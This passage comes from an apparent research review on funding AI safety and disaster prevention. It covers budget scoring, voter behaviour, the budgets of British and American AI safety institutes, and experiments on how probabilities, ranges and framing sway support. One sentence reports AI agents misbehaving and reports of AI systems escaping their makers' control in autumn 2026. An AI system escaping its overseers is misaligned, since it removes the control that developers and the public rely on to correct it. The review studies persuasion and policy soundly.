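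CBO produces a single cost estimate even for a fund that covers unpredictable accidents. For a 2023 bill to reimburse towns for cleaning up spills of hazardous materials, it estimated 80 spills a year at an average of $230,000 each, or about $18 million a year. It could do this because the Department of Transportation records such spills. A promise to cover extreme losses from AI, like the one for terrorism, would be much harder to price. Suppose it had a 1% chance each year of costing $100 billion. The average cost over ten years would be $10 billion, but about 90% of the time the government would pay nothing, so an estimate of the most likely outcome would be zero. If the true chance were 0.1% a year, the average would fall to $1 billion. CBO could get a figure for such a promise from a forecast, but not from a hedge argument.

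Safety research is easier to budget for because its cost doesn't depend on whether a disaster happens. CBO assessed two AI bills in 2024 without needing a probability of catastrophe. *H.R. 9466, AI Development Practices Act of 2024* (2024) estimated that the bill would cost $1 million over five years. For the other bill, which would have authorised $10 million for an AI centre, CBO found no effect on taxes or mandatory spending and did not estimate the effect on spending that Congress approves each year.

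The larger obstacle for research is that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) counts few of its benefits. CBO estimates effects on the federal budget, so a prevented death matters only if it changes taxes or federal payments. By convention, it also generally leaves out effects on the whole economy. It did so even for legislation on a coronavirus vaccine, though it acknowledged that a vaccine could speed up the recovery and raise tax revenue. A director who gave Congress a firm 10% forecast would therefore get no more credit for lives saved than one who gave a range. If the research might save the government anywhere from nothing to $10 billion, CBO would still need evidence for a single figure, and without it the sponsors would have to justify the full cost.

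People disagree about whether this is a flaw. Aspen Institute's *Budgeting for Disease Prevention and Health Promotion* argues that federal rules tend to understate the value of prevention. American Action Forum's *CBO Scoring of Preventive Health Measures* argues that prevention often doesn't save the government money, because many recipients would never have become ill. This is a good reason not to promise savings, but prevention can be worth paying for without them. The proposed Preventive Health Savings Act would let committee leaders request estimates that extend 20 or 30 years further. According to an unofficial summary on congress.wiki, Congress still couldn't use the savings in those longer estimates to meet its budget rules.

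### Do governments pay before a disaster?

Voters may give politicians little reason to budget for dangers in advance. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points there. Spending on preparedness had no measurable effect on votes, even when a project began and ended within a single presidential term. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

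Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. The margin of error implies a range of roughly $3 to $27, even if their assumptions about interest rates and how fast defences wear out are right. The estimate is also an average for past projects, and the next project may achieve less. But preparedness would still be a good investment at $3.

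*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the usual conclusion that voters don't care about prevention. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were also as likely to pass as other measures. Gilens and his colleagues suggest that voters rarely hear about prevention, whereas relief follows an event already in the news. Their results are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, because voters cannot reward spending they don't know about. Voters in Healy and Malhotra's data responded only to relief paid directly to individuals, which the recipients would almost certainly have noticed.

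Survey respondents also rated reasons for spending, and the most persuasive was that disasters cause enormous losses and "we must do what we can" to prevent them. This reason relies on the size of the loss and gives no probability, and a hedge argument might do the same. Agreeing with it in a survey is easier than giving up money for it, although support held up after respondents were reminded that more spending could mean higher taxes.

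A disaster might persuade governments to spend money where arguments seldom do, but the evidence for this is mixed too. Healy and Malhotra found that counties with more disaster damage did not receive measurably more preparedness money. After the attacks of September 2001, total preparedness spending rose from $1.75 to $3.55 a person between the 2000 and 2004 election periods, but most of the new money went to firefighting grants that the government designed mainly with terrorism in mind. Excluding those grants, spending fell from $1.59 to $0.53 a person. The attacks increased spending on the kind of disaster that had just happened and may have drawn attention away from floods and earthquakes.

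Congress did not fund the White House's plans to prepare for future pandemics, despite the catastrophe of Covid-19 and a plausible forecast of another pandemic. In September 2021, when Covid-19 had killed about 650,000 Americans, the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion on preparedness over seven to ten years. Eric Lander, the president's science adviser, compared the plan to the Apollo programme and warned that a worse pandemic could come within a decade. The White House wanted Congress to begin with $15–20 billion in a large social spending bill. The House passed a version with only a fraction of that sum, and the bill died in the Senate. In 2022 the president asked for $88 billion over five years, which Congress did not provide either. By contrast, Congress had approved $1.9 trillion for relief and recovery in a single law in March 2021.

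An asteroid explosion in 2013 probably helped increase NASA's budget for finding dangerous asteroids, but nobody can tell how much of the increase it caused. In February of that year, an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured around 1,500 people. Two months later, President Obama asked Congress to double the budget from about $20 million to $40 million, and Congress agreed. But NASA's inspector general reported in 2014 that the budget had been only $4 million in 2009, so it grew proportionally more before the explosion than after it. The 2013 request also included a plan to send astronauts to an asteroid, which gave NASA another reason to look for asteroids.

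Arguments had already persuaded Congress to act without a recent impact. In 2005, it ordered NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. But Congress did not provide enough money until much later, and by 2014 NASA had found only about a tenth of them.

The Thames plan is better evidence that a government will act on an argument alone, because climate change and long construction times, rather than a new flood in London, prompted it. It also had unusual advantages. The city already had a barrier with a limited design life, the defences protect 1.42 million people, and the early steps were fairly cheap. The most expensive decision is still to come, so the plan does not yet show that a government will pay billions without a disaster.

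Events short of a disaster can change officials' minds. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 local elected officials before the release of ChatGPT and about 500 afterwards. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Other things also changed that year, and local officials give up nothing by supporting a rule, but few arguments shift opinion so much so quickly.

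### What governments pay for AI safety

Congress gave the US government's AI testing centre up to $10 million for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but then withdrew the proposal because it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required" for the centre to do its job.

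Obernolte was unsure how much the work would cost, not how large the danger was, but his reasoning is the opposite of a hedge. Authorising money only allows Congress to provide it later, so a limit of $100 million would have kept more options open than one of $20 million without committing anyone to spend it.

The think tank IFP took a more practical approach: it listed the tasks the government had given the centre and estimated their cost. Security chiefs persuade company boards similarly, by pricing gaps in the company's defences. This approach requires neither a probability of disaster nor an admission of ignorance, but it does depend on the government having assigned the right tasks.

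By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it still received $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put this at about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. The American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

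Britain also funds outside researchers. The government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund through the institute in March 2025. The institute's Alignment Project has since raised more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing resources worth $250 million to Britain over five years, as Insurance Journal's *Nvidia Pledges $250 Million to UK AI Safety Research* (2026) reported. At $50 million a year, the pledge is five times the American centre's budget and more than half the British institute's. Researchers can't pay salaries with computing power, so the pledge is not equivalent to cash. Nvidia also gains if safer AI leads people to buy more chips.

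The reasons given for this spending differ:

| Spending or proposal | Stated reason | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|
| British Challenge Fund | "As AI capabilities advance, so do the risks"; public confidence will also increase adoption and growth | Hedge, plus economic benefit |
| British Alignment Project | "Building public trust" in technologies that are changing public services and creating jobs | Economic benefit |
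| Nvidia's pledge to Britain | "AI capability and safety must advance together" | Hedge |
| Research at the American centre's parent agency, including AI | To "enhance American competitiveness" | Competition |
| Obernolte's $100 million proposal | The centre has too many responsibilities for a smaller budget | Workload |

The fourth reason comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, which covers several sciences and agencies, so it is not specific to safety testing. None of the five reasons includes a probability or date for a catastrophe, which is some evidence that officials can ask for money without a forecast. But these are public statements, and the officials who approved the budgets may have had other reasons.

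None of the statements relies on a particular incident either, although Nvidia made its pledge after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed misbehaviour by their AI agents. In the United States, support for a bigger budget came before that autumn's alarm. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing". The centre's allocation was still $10 million in November. Budgets take time to change, so the incidents may still lead to more funding.

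A government's stated reason for funding safety research can affect what the money buys. If it funds the research because it expects the danger to grow, it has a reason to welcome a test that finds a serious flaw. If the aim is to build public trust and speed up adoption, publishing that flaw may seem counterproductive, at least in the short run.

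## Do people act more on a number or on an admitted range?

None of the official reasons for AI safety spending included a probability, but that does not show that omitting one helped win the money. To find out, researchers have to describe the same danger to similar people in different ways and compare what they do. Psychologists and economists have run many such experiments about floods, unemployment and Covid-19, mostly on members of the public.

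### What people offer for cover against rare disasters

Insurance suits such research because willingness to pay, the most a person would pay to reduce a risk, can be compared with the expected loss. Someone who offers less than the expected loss for full cover values it below its average payout.

A meta-analysis pooled 38 studies of insurance against floods, crop failures and other material losses with a chance of 5% or less. On average, people offered to pay 87% of the expected loss. That average depends heavily on the mix of studies, because people offered about 64% in surveys and about 146% in controlled experiments.

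Offers were about a fifth lower in studies that did not state the chance of a loss. This is only weak evidence against leaving the number out of a request, because participants were not randomly assigned to see it and the difference was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Offers also changed less than proportionally with the stated chance. The results imply that halving it from 2% to 1% lowers the average offer by about a third. If the imaginary board reacts the same way, stating a probability would help the director's request somewhat, and stating a lower one would hurt it less than expected.

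The pooled studies all concerned insurance. Safety research pays no compensation, so a board may offer less for it than for an insurance policy with the same expected benefit.

People may also ignore a danger completely if its chance falls below what researchers call a threshold of concern. In an online experiment to find this threshold, 1,041 Dutch homeowners imagined owning a house that a flood could damage by €60,000. They said what they would pay for insurance as the chance of a flood rose over nine decisions. Fifty-nine would not pay at any of the chances given. Of the rest, 80% would pay something at a chance of 1 in 10,000. Those who worried about floods, or expected to regret being uninsured in one, tended to start paying at lower chances, while income and education made no difference.

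By this measure, even 1%, the low end of the director's range, is a hundred times what most people need. Outside experiments, though, many people ignore dangers of that size. After Hurricane Harvey flooded parts of Texas in 2017, officials estimated that only 17% of the worst-affected residents had flood insurance. An experimenter tells people about the danger and asks them for a price, while a homeowner who has never seen a flood may never think about one. Board members who have never seen an AI disaster may likewise not think about one until the director's request arrives, so getting them to consider the danger may matter more than how the request states its probability.

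The exact sums people offer in such experiments are also somewhat suspect. Almost half of the Dutch participants offered more, at least once, to insure against a smaller chance of flooding than against a larger one.

### The same risk over a longer period

A homeowner who ignores a 1% annual chance of flooding might take more notice of a 22% chance of at least one flood in 25 years. The two figures describe the same risk, since 1 − 0.99²⁵ is about 22%. Psychologists call this kind of restatement broad bracketing.

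Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, tested it in six online experiments. Participants chose between a small certain loss and a 1% chance of a much larger one, for example between paying 45 cents and risking $45. In most of the experiments they chose 15 times and learned after each round whether the large loss had occurred. About one participant in 100 played for real money, usually with a stake of $95. Some saw the risk as 1% per round or per year, and others saw it as 26% over 30 rounds or years. The table gives their choices in the first round:

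| Experiment | Participants | Chose protection when shown 1% | Increase when shown 26% over 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract gamble | 1,076 | 58% | 11.7 points |
| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 62% | 15.2 points |
| Flood insurance, with losses carried into later rounds | 1,051 | 56% | 12.5 points |
| Flood insurance, residents of flood-prone counties | 1,019 | 72% | 5.7 points |

The effect generally lasted all 15 rounds, although among residents of flood-prone counties it disappeared for a round after they experienced a flood in the game. In another experiment, a five-year figure of 5% worked about as well as the 30-year figure.

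Some of the effect looks like a mistake. In the last experiment, people responded in much the same way to a 26% chance of flooding whether it covered 10 years or 200, even though the yearly risk is about 3% over 10 years and 0.15% over 200. They took some account of the longer period when the stated chance was above 50%.

If broad bracketing only misled people, it should stop working once they see both figures. Chaudhry and colleagues showed both to some of their participants, who lived in flood-prone counties. Over the whole game, this group bought insurance 3 percentage points more often than people who saw only the yearly figure, and about 2 points less often than people who saw only the 30-year figure. These small differences are less certain than they look, because the calculation treats each person's 15 choices as if 15 different people had made them.

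Bradt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Behaviorally-Informed Interventions on Flood Insurance Demand*, found no clear benefit from adding the 30-year figure to the yearly one. He asked 320 people how much they would pay to insure an imaginary house with an expected loss of $62.50 a month. Offers rose by $12.50 a month only when he also showed people pictures of floods and facts about recent hurricanes. A short lesson on interpreting probabilities seems to have lowered offers by about $11, perhaps because people who better understood a 1-in-100 chance noticed that it was small.

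The director's first draft already states the risk over a fairly long period. A 10% chance of disaster by the end of 2030 is about 2.6% a year if the risk is the same in each of four years. At that yearly rate, the chance over 20 years is 41%, which sounds far more alarming, and the second draft's range of 1% to 20% becomes 5% to 67%. Constant risk is a reasonable first approximation for a river with a long flood record, but there is no reason to expect it of a technology that changes every few months. A director who wants to use the 20-year figure should explain this assumption and give the yearly figure too, even if that makes the request less persuasive.

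### What an admitted range does to trust

A director who admits not knowing the probability may worry about looking incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this worry in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first, some participants read only an official estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read the estimate and a statement that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

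Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The table gives the change in trust compared with people who saw only the estimate, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary:

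| What people were judging | After a numerical range | After a vague statement |
|---|---|---|
| The number, in the four experiments | –0.15 | –0.55 |
| Its source, in the four experiments | No clear change | –0.21 |
| The number, in the 12 countries | –0.11 | –0.19 |
| Its source, in the 12 countries | No clear change | –0.09 |

A range therefore reduces trust only a little, and a vague admission of uncertainty usually reduces it more. This held even for migration. People who disliked immigration trusted the official figures less in general but reacted to the range no differently from anyone else. Van der Bles and colleagues also tested ranges on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a real article answered questions about it. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the rate seem slightly less certain but did not measurably reduce trust in the number, the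 statisticians or the journalist.

Most of these ranges describe the present, while the director's describes the future. Kerr and colleagues tested both kinds by showing 2,309 British people either the current number of Covid-19 deaths or a forecast for the following week. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Adding the range had no clear effect on trust in either the current number or the forecast. But in an earlier study that they cite, people who saw future Covid-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists generally.

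An average effect close to zero can also hide disagreement. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), a review of earlier research, reports that between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. On a board of ten, the second group would be one or two members, who could influence the others.

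The width of a range seems to matter less than its wording. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, people did not see the number as noticeably more or less certain. This helps a director whose range runs from 1% to 20%, but it also suggests that readers pay little attention to the information in a range.

People seem to trust a range more when it comes with a best estimate. In the third experiment, some people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. They trusted the figure about as much as people who saw no range. Others read only that it had fallen by between 17,000 and 215,000, and trusted the figure less by a little over a third of a standard deviation.

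The director's second draft begins with "Nobody knows how likely a disaster is", which is a vague admission, and then gives a range without a best estimate. If the staff's estimates centred on 5%, a better opening would be:

> The staff's best estimate of the chance of a disaster is 5%, and individual estimates run from 1% to 20%.

The director can still make a hedge argument by showing which parts of the range would justify the spending. But the board may argue about the 5% instead.

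People who trust a number also won't necessarily pay because of it, and participants in these trust experiments had no money to spend. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Prevent Natural Disasters?*, Guiso and Jappelli (2024) surveyed about 5,000 Italians in January 2024 on whether they would contribute to a possible public fund to protect areas at risk of floods and landslides. Some participants first read a short account of the floods that had hit the Romagna region eight months earlier, killing 15 people and displacing about 40,000. They were about 9 percentage points more likely to say they would contribute, and offered an average of €29 a year more. About half of the additional supporters would otherwise have been undecided.

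The account gave no probability of another flood, so a description of a disaster can win support for prevention without a forecast. But the experiment does not show that the description worked better than a number would have, because nobody received a number. The participants knew that the flood had really happened, so an imagined AI disaster might have less effect. The offers were also only answers to a survey.

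In the same experiment, Guiso and Jappelli told some participants that the policy would fail if only a few people contributed. This is true of many public projects, but hearing it lowered the share willing to contribute by 6 points. In a company racing its rivals, a director who explains that safety research works only if the rivals do it too may likewise give the board a reason to refuse to fund it.

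### From the public to officials and boards

Officials don't necessarily use ranges better than the average survey participant, even though they have more practice with evidence. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) ran experiments with policymakers, development workers and researchers, in collaboration with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants estimated how well a development programme worked, saw the results of a real evaluation and then estimated again. An early version of the study had 400 participants, 180 of them from workshops where about a third were policymakers.

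Policymakers started with more optimistic and more confident estimates than the other groups, although they said they knew less about the programmes. Participants in general changed their minds more after good news than after bad, and paid little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how precise a result is.

Suppose an official thinks the chance of an AI disaster is 2%, and a new study puts it at 10%. If the two estimates are equally reliable, the official should move to 6%. If the study's range is three times as wide as the official's, the study deserves a ninth as much weight as the official's estimate, and the official should move to 2.8%. An official who ignores the range moves to 6% in both cases. Admitting a wide range then doesn't hurt the request for safety spending, but it also doesn't keep the official from relying too much on the 10%.

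The preference for good news is more troubling. In these experiments, good news meant that a programme worked better than expected. If officials treat dangers in the same way, they will give more weight to the 1% end of a range than to the 20% end, as Ord feared when he imagined ministers choosing the date that suited them. They might also respond well to evidence that safety research works, because that is also good news. But experiments on development programmes alone are not enough to infer either reaction to AI risk.

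Forecasts can sway officials less than other people. At the 2015 climate conference in Paris, researchers asked policymakers how much they expected the planet to warm by 2100, showed them forecasts from climate models and then asked again. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* reports that they gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs. When the researchers repeated the main parts of the experiment with 113 business students, the students moved closer to the forecasts. The policymakers responded more when they saw each model's estimate as well as the overall range, but this made no difference to the students. The director could likewise list each staff member's estimate, which would also let the board see whether the 20% came from one person or from half the team.

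Other research gives a more favourable picture of officials. Nakajima (2021) found that American education policymakers preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own, so they do care about some signs of reliability. In *How Research Affects Policy*, a study of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities by Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020), mayors and other local officials were willing to pay personally to learn the results of evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they heard them. But evaluations measure what a policy has already achieved somewhere, and there has been no AI catastrophe to evaluate.

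Workshops with water managers come closer to the board's task, because the participants had a plan to make. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplied about 800,000 people in Southern California and expected perhaps 300,000 more by 2025. It imported roughly a third of its water and did not know how climate change would affect supplies. Researchers from RAND, an American research institute, compared several ways of presenting that uncertainty to its managers, including scenarios, probabilities and robust plans, meant to work acceptably across many possible futures. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents the workshops so that others can refine the approach.

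RAND later wrote that the analysis had "proved very helpful" to the agency. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the researchers were assessing their own work with a single client. It also doesn't separate the effect of the presentation from that of several sessions with experts.

Other agencies' later actions are more informative. *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning* describes how Denver's water utility moved to scenario planning and how the federal Bureau of Reclamation used robust decision-making in a study of the Colorado River. The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California also used robust decision-making, to choose which signs should make it change its plans. Organisations with large budgets can therefore plan without agreeing on one forecast. They still use expert judgement, however. Lempert, Berry and Tanverakul (2023), in *Elicitation of Climate Information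 to Support Water Agency Planning*, describe a workshop where San Francisco's water agency drew on experts' estimates because climate models alone may understate how much the climate could change.

The water agencies already had to supply water, so uncertainty affected which plan they chose, not whether they needed one. The director lacks that advantage because a board can respond to the same uncertainty by doing nothing.

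The broad bracketing result probably applies least to a board or a finance ministry, because someone on the staff can convert a 20-year risk back into a yearly one and may resent the attempt at persuasion. The findings on ranges are more likely to apply, since officials, like the public, seem to pay little attention to how wide a range is. Vivid descriptions may also work, because March and Shapira found that managers care more about the size of a possible loss than about its probability. But boards decide as a group and with other people's money, while nearly all of these experiments tested individuals. None of the experiments gave one group a forecast of a danger and another group a range, and then measured how much each spent on preventing it.

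## Has the insurance argument itself been tested?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives firms, officials or voters the same AI safety proposal, justified to some by a forecast and to others as insurance. In a simple test, researchers would randomly give people who approve budgets one of the director's two drafts or the request with no argument, then count how many in each group said yes.

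Finding enough people would be harder. If 50% would approve one draft and 60% the other, researchers would need about 770 people across the two groups to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If the gap were only five points, they would need about 3,100. AI companies don't have that many board members. Even Hatz's surveys of local officials reached only about 500 people at a time, enough to detect a gap of about 12 points.

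The remaining evidence is indirect. Economists and politicians have used the insurance argument for climate policy since the early 1990s, and researchers have tested other ways to justify climate policy and to warn people about AI.

### The insurance argument in climate policy

Alan Manne and Richard Richels set out an early version of the insurance argument for climate policy in their 1992 book *Buying Greenhouse Insurance*. They treated early cuts in carbon emissions as an insurance premium, whose right size depended on how soon people would learn how harmful warming is and on how cheap clean energy would become. The same year, governments agreed in the United Nations climate convention that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The convention did not require any country to cut its emissions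 by a set amount.

In 2015 George Shultz, who had been Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, made the insurance argument to his fellow Republicans. Reagan had supported the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, while some people still doubted the danger. Shultz called the treaty an insurance policy and wanted another one for the climate, including a carbon tax. The United States still has no national carbon tax. Even the ozone treaty is a doubtful success for the insurance argument, because American officials also had forecasts of extra deaths from skin cancer and a calculation that the treaty's benefits far exceeded its costs.

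Weitzman, Cowen and Manski have all compared climate policy with insurance since then. Governments have promised more than they have done. *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 140 countries, which produce 90% of greenhouse gas emissions, have adopted or announced climate neutrality targets. But a 2022 projection showed carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industry falling only from 36.6 billion tonnes in 2021 to 32 billion in 2050.

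Nobody can tell how much the insurance argument contributed to governments' climate promises and policies. Over the same decades, governments also heard forecasts, lived through floods and fires, and saw solar panels become cheap. The insurance argument alone could not have supplied the specific numbers in their best-known goals, such as keeping warming below 2°C.

### Changing the reason for a climate policy

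In *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) ran two experiments with 1,664 Americans to test whether the reason given for climate policy affects support for it. Some participants read that the policy would reduce the risks of climate change, while others read that it would bring jobs and new technology, strengthen communities or improve people's health. The reason made no reliable difference to how much people supported climate policy or to what they were willing to do themselves. The alternative reasons didn't work better on people who doubted that climate change was serious, either. In the first experiment, these reasons seemed if anything to reduce the doubters' support for policy, although that may have been chance.

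Bernauer and McGrath suggest that people have already heard so many competing claims about the climate that one more paragraph has little effect. They say this may not apply to people who know little about an issue or have weak opinions on it. If they are right, wording may matter more for AI, which most people have been thinking about for much less time. They also accept that they could have missed a real effect, and a small one would have been easy to miss with 1,664 people divided among several texts.

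A larger test had a similar result. Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*, asked 12,325 people in six European countries to judge proposals for more renewable energy, better energy efficiency and a minimum tax on energy for heating and transport. Half first read about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the need to secure energy supplies, and half about floods, droughts and the need to avoid further climate change. Neither text gave a probability. Average support was 4.79 out of 7 after the energy text and 4.76 after the climate text, a difference that chance could easily explain.

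That average combined opposite reactions. Compared with the energy text, the climate text raised support among people who said the climate crisis had most changed how they saw their future, and lowered it among those who named immigration or the economy. This result is less certain than it looks, because the text may have influenced which crisis people named. For example, 20.2% of climate-text readers put the economy first, compared with 22.4% of energy-text readers. Differences as large as those across the five groups would rarely occur by chance.

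The imaginary board could divide in the same way. If leaving out the forecast wins over three sceptics but loses three members who want a number, the director gains no votes overall.

The word "insurance" also seems to have little appeal of its own. For *Have Rising Insurance Rates Made Americans More Supportive of Climate Action?*, Sagatelova, Becker and de la Fuente surveyed 1,000 likely American voters in the summer of 2025. Only 10% chose a message about rising home insurance costs as the most effective. As a reason for climate action, "preventing natural disasters" beat "lowering insurance costs" by 12 points. These messages were about the price of actual insurance, so the survey did not test the idea that climate policy is itself a kind of insurance, but it suggests that many people associate insurance with an unwelcome bill.

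*The limits of alarm* (Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a worse forecast wins more support. In the first experiment, 3,019 people each read one of six scenarios for the year 2100, ranging from 1.5°C of warming and 15% more extreme weather events to 4°C and 200% more. They then rated, from 0 to 10, whether the state should pay for measures such as renewable power plants and whether they would accept higher taxes to fund them. Neither rating changed significantly with the scenario. A second experiment, with 3,997 people, kept the warming at 2.5°C and varied the kind of disaster, from floods to heatwaves, which made no consistent difference either.

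This should discourage a director who expects a 10% forecast to win much more money than a 2% forecast. But everyone in the first experiment saw a forecast, so the results can't show how people would respond to an argument without one. Rodon and his colleagues also acknowledge that their scenarios were abstract and that 2100 is a long way off. A disaster that could happen by 2030 may get more attention.

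Explaining how climate policies work raised support for them more than describing the effects of climate change did. Dechezleprêtre and his colleagues surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries in 2021 and 2022. One group watched a video about the effects of climate change on their own country, a second watched one about how three policies work, a third watched both, and a fourth watched neither. The policies were a ban on combustion-engine cars, a carbon tax that returns money to people, and a green infrastructure programme. The policy video raised support for the policies whether or not people also saw the effects video. The effects video alone hardly changed anyone's view of them.

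In the same survey, people's support for a policy depended mainly on whether they thought it would cut emissions and how they thought it would affect poorer households and their own. How worried they were about climate change did not predict their support, because most people were already worried. A board that doubts the danger may need to hear about it first. Still, each of the director's drafts has only one sentence on what the research would do, and neither explains how.

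### What the AI message tests compared

The video about the effects of climate change did make people more willing to donate money and sign a petition. So a message can make people more willing to act without changing their views of a policy. This matters for AI, where researchers have mostly measured people's willingness to take such actions.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations,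 and want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation.

This method ranks the six themes, so one has to come last even if all of them persuade people. The ranking also depends on a few sentences. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the score for the whole mental health theme.

A British trial found the same weakness in extinction messages. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act on different AI harms after reading about them. The online essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports scores of 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for human extinction. The scores seem to be relative to the most effective harm, so 14 doesn't mean 14% of people would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger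 was the only emotion that predicted whether people acted.

Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* is the lab's funding proposal for what appears to be the same project. The lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately, and its recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund. That is no reason to dismiss the trial, but since environmental harms came first, it would be good for another team to repeat it.

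Jobs came first in the American test but well behind environmental harms in the British one. The American test had no environmental theme, so the rankings partly reflect which themes each team included.

Since extinction did worst in both, it is tempting to conclude that people dislike forecasts and would prefer a hedge. That doesn't follow. The tests varied the kind of harm, whereas the hedge and forecast arguments differ in the reason they give for acting. These invented messages show the difference:

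| Harm | Forecast argument | Hedge argument |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | There is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2040, so we should pay for safety research. | Nobody knows how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, but a modest sum for safety research is worth paying in case it could. |
| Job losses | AI will replace 30% of office workers by 2030, so we should pay for retraining. | Nobody knows how many office workers AI will replace, but a modest retraining fund is worth paying for in case it replaces many. |

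Both teams compared harms, which are the rows of this table. A test of the hedge argument would compare the columns, but neither team included that argument in its messages.

If anything, the results should caution people who use the hedge argument. The argument depends on the most severe outcomes in the range, and for AI those often mean extinction, the subject that did worst. The director can partly avoid this problem because a $200 billion disaster is severe enough for the calculation but falls far short of extinction.

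Extinction messages may also work better than their rank suggests. The essay cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 British and American participants, in which accounts of existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms. It also credits a team of three at the campaign group ControlAI with using catastrophic risk to persuade over a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Politicians risk little by making a public statement, and nobody tried a different argument on a similar group of parliamentarians. But people who approve budgets may be more like these parliamentarians than like the average survey participant.

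AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports another survey, from June 2026, which asked 1,007 likely American voters directly about policy, with eight questions on federal oversight of advanced AI. Support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation. One question likened a formal review of AI to the approval process for new drugs, which requires no forecast of catastrophe, and 68% preferred the review to a light-touch approach. However, the eight questions don't cleanly test which reasons persuade voters, because the proposals and the alternatives changed along with the wording.

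Support for a ban on local data centres depended heavily on the alternative offered. 57% of voters wanted the ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was one with safety rules. The institute described the ban in the same words both times. A board choosing between $50 million and nothing may likewise decide differently from one that can also choose $20 million, although the voters, unlike the board, did not have to fund their choice.

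Presenting safety research as a way to enjoy AI's benefits, as the British government does when it talks about public trust, may avoid frightening people but could backfire. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative account of AI's effects on the environment. The positive account lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidising the adoption of AI-enabled technology. The experiment did not mention safety research, but people who hear mainly about benefits may see less need for protection.

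### The case for specific scenarios

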